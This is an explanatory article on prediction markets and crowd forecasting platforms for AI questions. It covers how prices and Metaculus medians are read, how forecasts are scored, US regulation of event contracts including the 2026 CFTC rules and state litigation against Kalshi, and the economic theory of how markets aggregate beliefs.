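# Prediction markets and crowd forecasting platforms on AI questions

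## What forecasting platforms are and how to read their numbers

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect many people's judgements about future events and publish a combined, regularly updated forecast. Some are prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose payout depends on what happens. Others ask people for a probability and combine the answers. The best-known platforms for questions about artificial intelligence are Polymarket and Kalshi, where traders stake real money; Manifold, where they stake play money they can't cash out; and Metaculus, where forecasters risk only their score and reputation.

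All four have carried questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as smart as a person. Some of the answers are probabilities and others are dates. On Kalshi, traders buy and sell a contract that pays out if OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announces by a given date that it has attained AGI. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page in a crypto wallet that offers the contract, showed 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Polymarket has had a similar contract, and an undated article in The Information reported odds of 11% to 15% on both exchanges for an OpenAI announcement in the following year. In Manifold's *AGI When?*, traders bet play money on the year in which an AI will be able to pass a demanding Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a human. In May 2026,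 the page showed an "expected" year of 2046. On 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with a range from 26 March 2028 to October 2036, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

At least part of the sixteen-year gap between Manifold and Metaculus comes from the wording of their questions. The Metaculus question requires a single system that meets several criteria, including passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. A Manifold user copied that question and its criteria into a market called *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Few people had traded on the copy, but in April 2026 its expected year was 2036, a decade earlier than in the other Manifold market.

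An expected year is a mean, so one very late scenario can make it much later than the median. If 2028, 2030, 2036 and 2090 are equally likely arrival years, the median is 2033 and the mean is 2046.

The Kalshi contract concerns a different event again, a company's announcement that it has achieved AGI, for which passing a test is neither necessary nor sufficient. A related contract pays if any company makes the announcement. Its rules, as reproduced in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, require the company to state outright that it has achieved AGI, so "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" does not qualify. In June 2026, that contract stood at 64% for an announcement before 2029.

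### What a price means

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a YES share in some AI event costs 30 cents. A buyer who turns out to be right collects $1 and clears 70 cents; a buyer who turns out to be wrong loses the 30. If the true chance is *p*, the average result per share is *p* × $1 − $0.30, which comes to zero at *p* = 30%. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents a share and has a reason to buy. Someone who thinks it is 20% has a reason to buy a NO share at about 70 cents instead. That is why people read the price as a probability, and Polymarket tells its users to do so: 65 cents means a chance of about 65%. (Fees push the break-even point up a little, and a long wait for the payout pushes it up further.)

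Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi trade with each other through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. On Polymarket, $1 of collateral creates one YES share and one NO share, so the pair is always worth $1 when the market resolves. Holders can sell before the outcome is known. Someone may therefore buy AGI shares at 30 cents on a guess that the price will reach 45 cents after the next big model release, even if they have no view about AGI.

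Traders usually can't buy or sell at the percentage a prediction market displays. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, would go public at a valuation of $1.50 to $1.75 trillion. A YES share cost 68.3 cents and a NO share 37.3 cents, so a pair that pays $1 cost $1.056. Buying NO at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling YES at 62.7 cents, and 65.5 is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. Lower on the same page, Polymarket gave the chance as 68%, so two reporters could copy the page correctly on the same afternoon and still report different figures.

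The gap grows when a question has many answers. That market had eight, and buying one YES share in each cost a total of $1.14 for a certain return of $1. The midpoints add up to about 101%, so they give a better estimate of the market's forecast.

Metaculus's headline number is the community prediction rather than a price. It is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight and excludes bots' forecasts by default. Metaculus hides it when a question first opens so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones. The median can move even if nobody changes their mind. In an example from the Metaculus FAQ, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. It falls to 60% when Cedar joins with a forecast of 20%, and to 50% when Bailey withdraws. Older articles sometimes quote the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by their past accuracy and was retired in November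 2024.

### Who asks, who gains and who decides

Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus, and volunteer moderators elected by users edit and approve it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to say definitively whether the event had happened. One of their examples, which even such a person might struggle to settle, is whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators". Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and they can also void it, in which case nobody gets a score.

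Manifold is much looser. Ordinary users write the questions, and a question's creator normally decides its outcome. *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* was based on a podcast guess that the speaker described as low-confidence. The answer to *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on whether the creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. After the creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, a commenter had to ask the traders what they thought of tying the outcome to another market. The price on such a question is partly a forecast of one person's judgement, though that doesn't make it worthless as a forecast.

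The real-money venues choose their own listings. In a filing with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, Kalshi lists its contracts by name and certifies that its rules comply with the law. Kalshi then settles each contract against the source named in the rules, which for the OpenAI contract is OpenAI. Polymarket manages the creation of its markets, according to *What are prediction markets*, a help page from MetaMask, another crypto wallet. The page says Polymarket manages their resolution too, which is too simple because outsiders take part. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else then has two hours to dispute it with a bond of their own. After a second dispute, holders of the crypto token UMA vote on the outcome. The documentation also says that a market's rules decide the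 outcome and its title only describes the question.

Platforms differ in what forecasters can win as well as in what they can lose. Forecasters on Polymarket and Kalshi win cash. Manifold uses a play currency and offered new users Ṁ1,000 of it. In the market on OpenAI's 2025 claim, a single purchase of Ṁ500, half that starting balance, moved the price from 23% to 15%. Metaculus awards medals and leaderboard places. When it introduced its current scoring system, Metaculus explained that a Peer score compares a forecaster with others on the same question and a Baseline score compares them with chance. Its tournaments also pay cash prizes, which it divides according to performance.

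### Yes/no, numeric and date questions

Yes/no questions are the simplest. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters estimated an 87% chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation, and a 1% chance that humans will go extinct within five years of AGI.

For numeric questions, which ask for a quantity, Metaculus forecasters draw a whole probability distribution, and the site shows the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. For the highest score that any system would reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, the October median was 96.5, with a range of 94.4 to 98.3. The range covers only the middle half of the probability, though readers easily mistake it for the outer limits. For the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, for example, the median was 28.1 and the range was 8.45 to 117, so forecasters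 put a quarter of the probability on more than 117 months.

Date questions work the same way. A range of March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI leaves a one-in-four chance of an earlier date and a one-in-four chance of a later one. Some of the probability can fall on very distant dates. In August 2025, 1.4% of the probability on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was on dates after 2199.

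An event contract can only pay or not pay, so exchanges split numeric and date questions into yes/no contracts. Polymarket divided Anthropic's valuation into seven ranges and added an outcome for no stock-market debut by the end of 2027. For dates, exchanges list a series of deadlines. *Forecasting AGI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats Manifold's deadlines as points on a curve of the chance that AGI has arrived by each date. Subtracting the chance at one deadline from the chance at the next gives the chance for the interval between them. Kalshi's April prices for OpenAI imply 15% before 2027, 11% during 2027, 18% across 2028 and 2029, and 56% for later or never. These prices don't give a median date because the cumulative chance stays below 50% through the last deadline.

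Splitting a question into separate contracts can also leave some outcomes uncovered. Kalshi has nine contracts on which company's model will lead the coding table of LiveBench, a public benchmark, on 31 December 2026. Traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic in late August, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If a company without a contract comes first, all nine pay nothing. A model from one such company, Abacus.AI, was fifth in the table at the time, and a panel of eight experts put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%.

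### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely should come true. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. Suppose 30 out of 100 questions resolve yes. A forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help identify which 30. A second forecaster who says 90% on 25 of the questions and 10% on the other 75, and is right about as often as those numbers imply, is also calibrated but far more useful.

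The Brier score reflects that difference. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* codes an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that number from the forecast, squares the result and averages over all questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives 90% to a model release that happens, 60% to an AI bill that fails, and 20% to OpenAI claiming within 30 days of GPT-5's release that the model is AGI (a real Metaculus question, which resolved No). The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, so the Brier score is about 0.14.

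| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 |
| 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 |
| 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |
| Average | | 0.137 | −0.41 |

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. The two calibrated forecasters above would score about 0.21 and 0.09.

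The last column is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, it is 0 if the forecaster gave the right answer 100% and minus infinity if they gave it 0%. The log score separates degrees of overconfidence more sharply than squared error does. When a forecast is wrong, going from 99% to 99.9% confidence raises the squared error only from 0.980 to 0.998, but lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm because the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters for rare, consequential events.

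Both are proper scoring rules, which the LessWrong reference page *Scoring Rules* defines as rules under which the best strategy is to write down one's true beliefs. For example, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and a worse score of 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Numeric and date questions can be scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier score over every possible cut-off. Suppose general AI arrives in 2033. The Metaculus quartiles gave a 25% chance of arrival by March 2028 and 50% by November 2030. It had not arrived by either date, so the squared errors are 0.0625 and 0.25. They gave 75% by October 2036, when it had arrived, so that squared error is also 0.0625. The three average 0.125. The full calculation does this at every point on the scale, so a forecast scores better for being close,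 whereas the log score depends only on how much probability was on the exact outcome. It is worth checking which direction is good, because lower is better for Brier and CRPS, but the Metaculus track record page has used a log score where higher is better. At least one careful reader mistook the better of two results for the worse.

A good forecaster can get a mediocre Brier score if the questions are hard to predict. A calibrated forecaster who says *p* scores (1 − *p*)² with probability *p* and *p*² with probability 1 − *p*, which averages out to *p*(1 − *p*). That is about 0.05 at 5% or 95%. At 50% it is 0.25, the same score as someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question, and better calibration cannot lower it. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus used this point to defend the community's score of 0.207 on 64 resolved AI questions. They simulated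 a world in which the community's average probabilities were exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. As they acknowledged, this does not show that the community was calibrated, but 64 questions are too few to rule it out.

A single miss proves even less. When a platform gives an event a 95% chance and it doesn't happen, the squared error is large, at 0.90. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes twenty independent forecasts at 95% has a 64% chance of at least one such miss. Five or more misses in twenty would be much stronger evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of missing that many.

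## How the venues developed and what the law allows

Modern prediction markets began in 1988, when business school faculty at the University of Iowa opened a small exchange, later called the Iowa Electronic Markets. People at the university traded on the vote shares of George H. W. Bush and Michael Dukakis. They staked small amounts of real money, so the exchange might have needed a licence from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Instead of licensing the exchange, CFTC staff sent Iowa no-action letters in 1992 and 1993, promising not to recommend enforcement if it kept to certain conditions. These included a research purpose, no profit for the operators and a limit of $500 per trader.

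The Foresight Exchange opened on the web in 1994 and used play money. It grew out of the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for markets on scientific disputes. Users wrote the claims, some of which ran for decades. A few concerned machine intelligence, but they did not form a distinct category.

Intrade, a Dublin company, brought real-money trading to a mass audience, and journalists routinely quoted its prices during the 2008 and 2012 US elections. It had no US licence. The CFTC sued it in November 2012 for selling unregistered options to Americans, and Intrade told its US customers to close their accounts. It stopped all trading in March 2013 after finding irregularities in its finances.

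DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a Policy Analysis Market for trading on political and military developments in the Middle East. In July 2003 two senators denounced the project as betting on terrorism (a sample screen on its website had mentioned an assassination), and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before it had opened. Companies had less trouble running markets for their own staff. Hewlett-Packard ran small ones on printer sales in the late 1990s, and Google opened a larger one in 2005 on topics such as product launch dates. These markets drew on what employees knew about their own projects, and outsiders never saw the prices.

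PredictIt, a political market run by Victoria University of Wellington, opened to Americans in 2014 under a no-action letter much like Iowa's, with a limit of $850 per contract. In 2022 CFTC staff withdrew the letter and told PredictIt to wind down. Traders and academics sued, and a federal appeals court kept the site open, but the episode showed that a no-action letter gives little protection.

AI became a regular category on Metaculus, which two physicists and their collaborators launched in 2015. Metaculus had no trades to regulate, and it could ask for a date or a quantity as easily as a yes-or-no answer. In 2020 it opened its question on the first general AI system, and by the end of that year it was running a tournament on AI progress.

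Crypto developers were meanwhile trying to build prediction markets without an operator. Augur, which opened in 2018, ran on the Ethereum blockchain and let holders of its token decide how markets resolved. Few people used it, and markets on the deaths of public figures appeared within weeks. Polymarket followed in 2020, also built on crypto but run by a company. Kalshi sought regulatory approval before launching, was approved as an exchange in November 2020 and opened for trading in 2021. Manifold, which launched around the start of 2022, let anyone create a play-money market in a minute or so, and AI questions multiplied there after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2024 Polymarket regularly offered contracts on which company had the best AI model.

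The licensed exchanges grew little until 2021, then very quickly. They listed an average of five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Sports reportedly account for more than 85% of the trading on Kalshi, so the court cases that are deciding the legal position of AI contracts are about football.

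### Event contracts under federal law

The Commodity Exchange Act is the main US statute on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Congress created the CFTC in 1974 to administer it. The Act defines almost everything except onions and box-office receipts as a commodity, and the CFTC treats events as commodities too. An exchange that offers event contracts to the public must register as a "designated contract market". HedgeStreet was the first prediction market to register, in 2004.

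Until 2000, an exchange had to show the CFTC that a new futures contract was not contrary to the public interest. In judging this, the agency considered whether people could be expected to use the contract for hedging or for setting prices "on more than an occasional basis". A contract about which chatbot tops a leaderboard might well have failed this test. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 removed the test and the need for approval. Since then, exchanges have been able to certify new contracts themselves, so Kalshi can add a contract on a new AI model without waiting for permission.

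Congress restored part of the old control in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under the Act's "special rule", the CFTC "may determine" that an event contract is contrary to the public interest, and so bar it, if it involves activity unlawful under federal or state law, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or something similar that the agency names by regulation. In 2011 the CFTC adopted Rule 40.11, which on its face bans every contract in the five named categories. The agency did not define "gaming", and in practice it kept judging contracts individually.

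Kalshi's election case depended on what it means for a contract to "involve" gaming or illegal activity. Kalshi had certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, and in 2023 the CFTC barred them. The agency reasoned that buying such a contract means staking money on an election, which amounts to gaming and is prohibited in many states. Kalshi replied that what a contract involves should depend on its underlying event, and an election is not a game. In 2024 a federal district court in Washington agreed with Kalshi. It held that the contracts involved elections and politics, not gaming or illegal activity, so the CFTC had no power to consider whether they were contrary to the public interest.

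That ruling also matters for AI contracts. If trading a contract were enough to make it "gaming", a contract on which company will lead a coding benchmark could have faced much the same objection as one on which party will win the Senate.

During the case, the CFTC proposed a rule that would have defined gaming to include elections and banned all contracts in the named categories. After the presidency and the agency's leadership changed, the CFTC dropped its appeal against Kalshi in 2025 and withdrew the proposed rule in February 2026.

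In January 2022 Polymarket paid a $1.4 million penalty to settle CFTC charges that it had offered event contracts without registering, and it agreed to close the markets that broke the rules. It blocked US traders and kept operating abroad. In July 2025 it bought QCEX, a small exchange that already had a licence, and late that year it began admitting Americans to a separate US venue. A price from Polymarket's international site may therefore come from a contract that Americans can't legally trade.

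### The 2026 rule

The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), proposed in June, would replace Rule 40.11 and is openly friendly to the industry. The agency describes event contracts as a source of economically useful information and puts trading on registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion in 2025.

The proposed changes would require the CFTC to judge contracts one by one instead of banning whole categories. A contract would "involve" an activity only if something in that activity determines how the contract settles, which is essentially the interpretation on which Kalshi won its case. "Gaming" would mean an activity with rules that people typically do for recreation or to entertain others, and whose measurable results depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. This definition covers sports and casino games but not elections or awards. In a memo,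 the law firm Cahill lists economic indicators and political outcomes among the subjects outside the review and notes that contracts already trading would not be exempt.

The proposal also changes the public interest test. Under the pre-2000 test, a contract needed a hedging or pricing use. The Congressional Research Service explains that such a use would still count heavily in a contract's favour but would no longer be required, because useful information can be a benefit in itself. A particular risk of manipulation, vague settlement criteria, or a particular risk that insiders will exploit what they know would count against a contract. Contracts on terrorism, assassination and war would be "highly likely" to fail. Most contracts on the results of professional and college games would pass, while those on injuries, refereeing decisions or single plays probably would not.

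The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). Gayed (2026) writes in an investor newsletter, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, that the rule keeps the narrow meaning of "involve" and the contract-by-contract review. It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, which means early February 2027 at the earliest.

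A day earlier, the agency had proposed restrictions on how prediction markets promote themselves. Gayed lists undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds and credit-card deposits among the proposal's targets. On 23 November, the CFTC announced a third measure, which sets separate data-reporting requirements for certain event contracts whose traders put up the full amount they could lose. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reprints the announcement.

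None of this settles whether states can treat the same contracts as illegal gambling.

### The fight with the states

Kalshi began listing contracts on sports results in January 2025, and gambling regulators in several states soon ordered it to stop. Kalshi sued them, arguing that federal law overrides state gambling law.

Kalshi's case starts from the definition of a swap that Congress added to the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010. A swap includes a contract whose payment depends on whether or to what extent an event happens, provided the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Kalshi argues that a contract on a big game qualifies because the result affects sponsors, hotels and broadcasters. The Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on registered exchanges. The agency supports Kalshi on this, and in the June proposal it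 also argues that when Congress wanted to exclude something, such as onions, it did so expressly.

The states reply that Congress would not have taken away their authority over gambling without saying so. California and other states argued in briefs supporting New York and Wisconsin that displacing their laws would undercut their traditional role in regulating gambling and protecting vulnerable people, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Defends State Gambling Laws Against Kalshi, Again* (2026). Tupikova's *Dodd, Gensler and the AGA Tell the Supreme Court* (2026), published on a gambling trade site, reports that former senator Christopher Dodd, whose name is on the 2010 Act, and Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC when it implemented the Act, have both told the Supreme Court that the law did not make the agency a betting regulator. Their statements help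 the states, though courts generally give more weight to a statute's words than to what its authors recall years later.

The states' more successful argument has been that Kalshi's reading of "swap" is too broad. Members of the public may enter into swaps only on a registered exchange. If a contract on a football game is a swap, then an ordinary bet on the same game looks like one too, and every state-licensed sportsbook in the country has been breaking federal law since Dodd-Frank took effect.

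In October 2026 the CFTC tried to close that gap with two rules, summarised in VitalLaw's legal news report *CFTC*. Under one, casino games and sportsbook bets are not swaps, partly because the house sets the price, customers can't normally trade a bet on an open market, and no clearing house guarantees it. The other, still a proposal, would confirm that event contracts on sports, politics, culture and weather are swaps. The same wager on a game is therefore a derivative on Kalshi and gambling at a sportsbook. This distinction makes some sense, since a trader on an exchange can exit at a market price, while a sportsbook customer usually depends on the house's offer. But the statutory definition doesn't mention who supervises the seller, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

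Appeals courts have split. In April 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled for Kalshi. The court said that Congress had created the CFTC to replace a patchwork of state regulation, in a passage the agency quotes in its June proposal. On 28 August the Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada. Five days later, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to take its case. NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether federal commodities regulators or state gambling authorities should regulate sports betting on Kalshi.

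Pressure on the Court has grown since. Ohio led 38 other states and the District of Columbia in urging it to hear the case, and a Native American tribe and the National Football League filed in support (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). On 9 November the law professor Steve Vladeck counted three divided circuits and expected that the justices would soon have to step in, though they had not yet done so (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*).

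In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Vladeck recounts, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies. Kalshi's own suit against Utah is before the Tenth Circuit, where 37 attorneys general have backed the state, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Defends State Gambling Laws Against Kalshi* (2026). The Second Circuit had not ruled on a case from Connecticut by 2 December, Tupikova (2026) reported in *California Joins States Backing Connecticut Against Kalshi*. California sued Kalshi around the same date. CBS News noted in *California sues Kalshi, alleging prediction market is running illegal sports betting operation* that the state's voters had rejected two measures to legalise sports betting four years earlier.

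### What the word "swap" would mean for AI contracts

If the CFTC's reading prevails, nearly all AI contracts on licensed exchanges are probably safe from state gambling law, because events such as an AI bill, a stock-market debut or a change at the top of a leaderboard have potential commercial consequences. The agency specifically named contracts on the timing or content of legislation as an example of a useful hedge. A start-up that an AI bill would put out of business could buy YES shares on the bill's passage as a sort of insurance.

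Federal limits would remain. People don't run coding benchmarks for recreation, so a leaderboard contract falls outside the June definition of gaming, but a contract on a chess tournament between AI models might fall inside it. A contract on whether someone uses an AI system in a criminal cyberattack or a particular war would fall directly under the special rule.

A narrower reading of "swap" would cover some AI contracts but not others. In 2025 Andrew Gordon, a federal district judge in Nevada, distinguished between an event's occurrence and its outcome. On his reading, a swap depends on whether something happens, while who wins a game is an outcome. By that test, contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI or Congress will pass an AI bill look like swaps, while a contract on which company will be first in the LiveBench coding table looks more like a bet on an outcome. The distinction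 is hard to apply consistently, because outcomes such as "Anthropic is first on 31 December" or "the Chiefs win on Sunday" can also be described as things that either happen or don't.

Courts could also read "economic consequence" strictly and require a closer link between the event and money. Under that reading, a contract on Anthropic's valuation would easily qualify, but one on whether an executive says "AGI" in a podcast might not.

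If a contract fell outside the definition and no other federal category covered it, its legality would depend on each state's gambling law. Some of those laws are broad. New York's covers staking something of value on "a future contingent event" outside the bettor's control or influence, which describes most AI contracts reasonably well.

Even if event contracts are swaps, states may still be able to apply their gambling laws to them. In August 2025 a federal judge in Maryland refused to protect Kalshi from that state's regulators, finding that Congress had not clearly displaced state gambling law. If the Supreme Court agreed, states could act against AI contracts that were valid under federal law. An exchange might then block residents of those states, and AI markets would lose some of their traders. States have so far focused mostly on sports, so this is more a risk for AI contracts than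 a present problem.

Some contracts about companies may be *security-based swaps*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, oversees these swaps, and the public can trade them only on a national securities exchange. The category includes contracts on an event that concerns a single issuer of securities and directly affects its finances. A contract on Anthropic's valuation at its stock-market debut is an obvious candidate, and one on a benchmark result is a much weaker one. *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, notes that the SEC and CFTC asked for public comment in June 2026 on which contracts count as security-based swaps. A victory for Kalshi over the states would not settle that question, because the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction doesn't extend to security-based swaps.

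### Play money, reputation and other countries

Manifold and Metaculus are largely outside this dispute. US laws generally treat an activity as gambling only if it involves a stake of value, an element of chance and a prize. Manifold users can buy extra play money but can no longer win cash, because the site's experiment with cash prizes has ended. Metaculus tournaments pay cash, but entry is free, so forecasters stake nothing of value. Both sites can therefore ask questions that a licensed exchange would struggle to list, including ones on AI-enabled terrorism, war or human extinction.

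Outside the United States, regulators usually treat event contracts either as gambling or as binary options, an older name for contracts with the same all-or-nothing payout. Britain does both: its financial regulator banned the sale of binary options to ordinary consumers in 2019, while betting exchanges such as Betfair take bets on politics under gambling licences. In 2017, securities regulators in most Canadian provinces banned binary options with terms under 30 days for individuals. That ban by itself would not cover a longer contract, such as one on whether AGI will arrive before 2030.

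Many countries have objected to Polymarket operating without local gambling licences. It closed its markets to bettors in France in late 2024 after the French gambling regulator began an inquiry. Switzerland, Belgium, Poland and Singapore blocked or blacklisted the site within a few months, and Australia followed in August 2025.

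## Theory of how trades and forecasts become a probability

The theoretical case for prediction markets usually starts with *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), an essay on central planning by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that nobody holds all the knowledge an economy needs. Much of it is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. In his main example, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, and tin users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know what happened. He compared prices to a telecommunications system in which producers only have to watch a few dials.

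Facts about AI are scattered in much the same way. One person knows that a data centre is behind schedule, another that a Senate committee has lost interest in a bill, and a third has spent a week finding out that a new model is worse at coding than advertised. If each of them trades, the price can reflect all three facts without anyone collecting them. But tin users buy tin because they need it, and few people need a contract on which company leads a leaderboard. A theory of prediction markets therefore has to explain why people trade at all, and why the resulting price should be a probability, not just a number between 0 and 1.

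### Why anyone would take the other side

Suppose a trader thinks an AI bill has a 40% chance of passing and sees YES shares offered at 30 cents. Before buying, the trader might wonder why somebody is selling. Perhaps the seller has talked to the committee's staff.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) formalized this worry as a theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. They assumed that traders have already done any hedging they want, are indifferent to risk or dislike it, and agree on how to interpret evidence. Each trader then learns something in private. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to trade (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on), nobody can expect to gain from the trade. If they all dislike risk, they don't trade at all.

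Their example is a $1 bet at even odds between two people, here called Ann and Bob. Ann wins if outcome A happens, and Bob wins if it doesn't. One of five signals occurs, but Ann and Bob can each only narrow down which one it was.

| Signal | Chance of the signal | Chance of A given the signal | What Ann knows | What Bob knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
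| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 occurs. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks A is 67% likely. Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks A is 33% likely. Both like the bet and will make it if they think no further.

Now suppose they think harder. Bob would refuse the bet at signal 1, because A is then 80% likely. So if Ann has narrowed the signal to 1 or 2 and Bob still accepts, it must be 2, where she has only a 25% chance of winning. She should refuse in that case, and also at signal 5. Bob can work this out. If he has narrowed the signal to 4 or 5 and Ann accepts, it must be 4, which is bad for him, so he should refuse too. Only at signal 3 would both accept, and there A is exactly 50% likely. The bet is worth nothing to either of them, and a slight dislike of risk is enough to stop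 it. (The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the joke about not wanting to join any club that would have him as a member.)

In Milgrom and Stokey's model, the price still moves when private information arrives. It can reveal everything the traders know even though nobody trades, but no trader can profit from that information.

That causes a second problem, because information costs money. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz asked what happens if the price reveals everything. Someone who spends $200 worth of time studying a bill then learns nothing they couldn't have learned from the price, so they stop. Once everyone has stopped, the price reflects no research and research becomes profitable again, so neither state can last. Their solution was to add random changes in supply, so that an uninformed trader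 who sees the price rise can't tell whether someone has learned something. The price then reveals only part of what informed traders know, which leaves them enough of an advantage to cover the cost of their research. The price reveals more when information is cheaper or better.

Most economists explain both puzzles by saying that some people trade for bad reasons. Black (1986), in *Noise*, called them noise traders. Some mistake noise for information, and others simply like to trade. On an AI market, they might buy YES after an exciting product demonstration or because they want their favourite company to win. Noise traders lose money as a group, and their losses pay for informed traders' research.

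It is less clear that more noise traders make a price more accurate. In Grossman and Stiglitz's worked example, extra noise attracts just enough extra informed traders to leave the price exactly as informative as before. Black expected prices to get worse, because informed traders won't risk enough money to cancel out the noise, but he acknowledged that in a model by Albert Kyle more noise traders can make a market more efficient. So theory doesn't settle whether more gamblers would make the price of an AI contract more accurate. Black also used a fairly loose standard for calling a stock market efficient, requiring only that the price be between half and twice the true value at least 90% of the time. For a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and an event whose true chance is 30%, that would allow any price from 15 to 60 cents.

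The no-trade theorem assumes that people agree about what the evidence means, so people who disagree about this can also have a rational reason to bet. Two people may see the same benchmark result and come to opposite conclusions about when AGI will arrive. People who have read the same papers still disagree widely about AGI, so Black's view that differences in belief must ultimately come from differences in information seems too strong here.

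### Whose belief the price measures

Even if people trade, the price need not equal their average belief. Researchers had called prices "market probabilities" for years before Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, criticized them for citing Hayek without formally analyzing how a market combines opinions.

In Manski's model, each trader has a fixed budget, unrelated to their beliefs, and cares only about expected winnings. Traders therefore put their whole budget on YES if they think the chance is above the price, and on NO if they think it is below. At a price of 75 cents, $75 buys 100 YES shares or 300 NO shares at 25 cents each. Every YES share needs a matching NO share, so there must be three times as many YES buyers as NO buyers. A price of 75 cents therefore means that 75% of traders put the chance above 75%.

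The average belief can therefore be far from the price. The 75 cents was a real price from October 2002, for a contract on Saddam Hussein losing power by June 2003. If a quarter of the traders had thought there was no chance and the rest had put it just above 75%, the average would have been about 56%. If a quarter had put it just below 75% and the rest had been certain, the average would have been about 94%. In general, a price *p* is compatible with any average between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². For Kalshi's April price of 44% on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030, the average could be anywhere from 19% to 69%. Letting traders learn from the price doesn't help if they move only part of the way towards it, because the same people remain above and below it.

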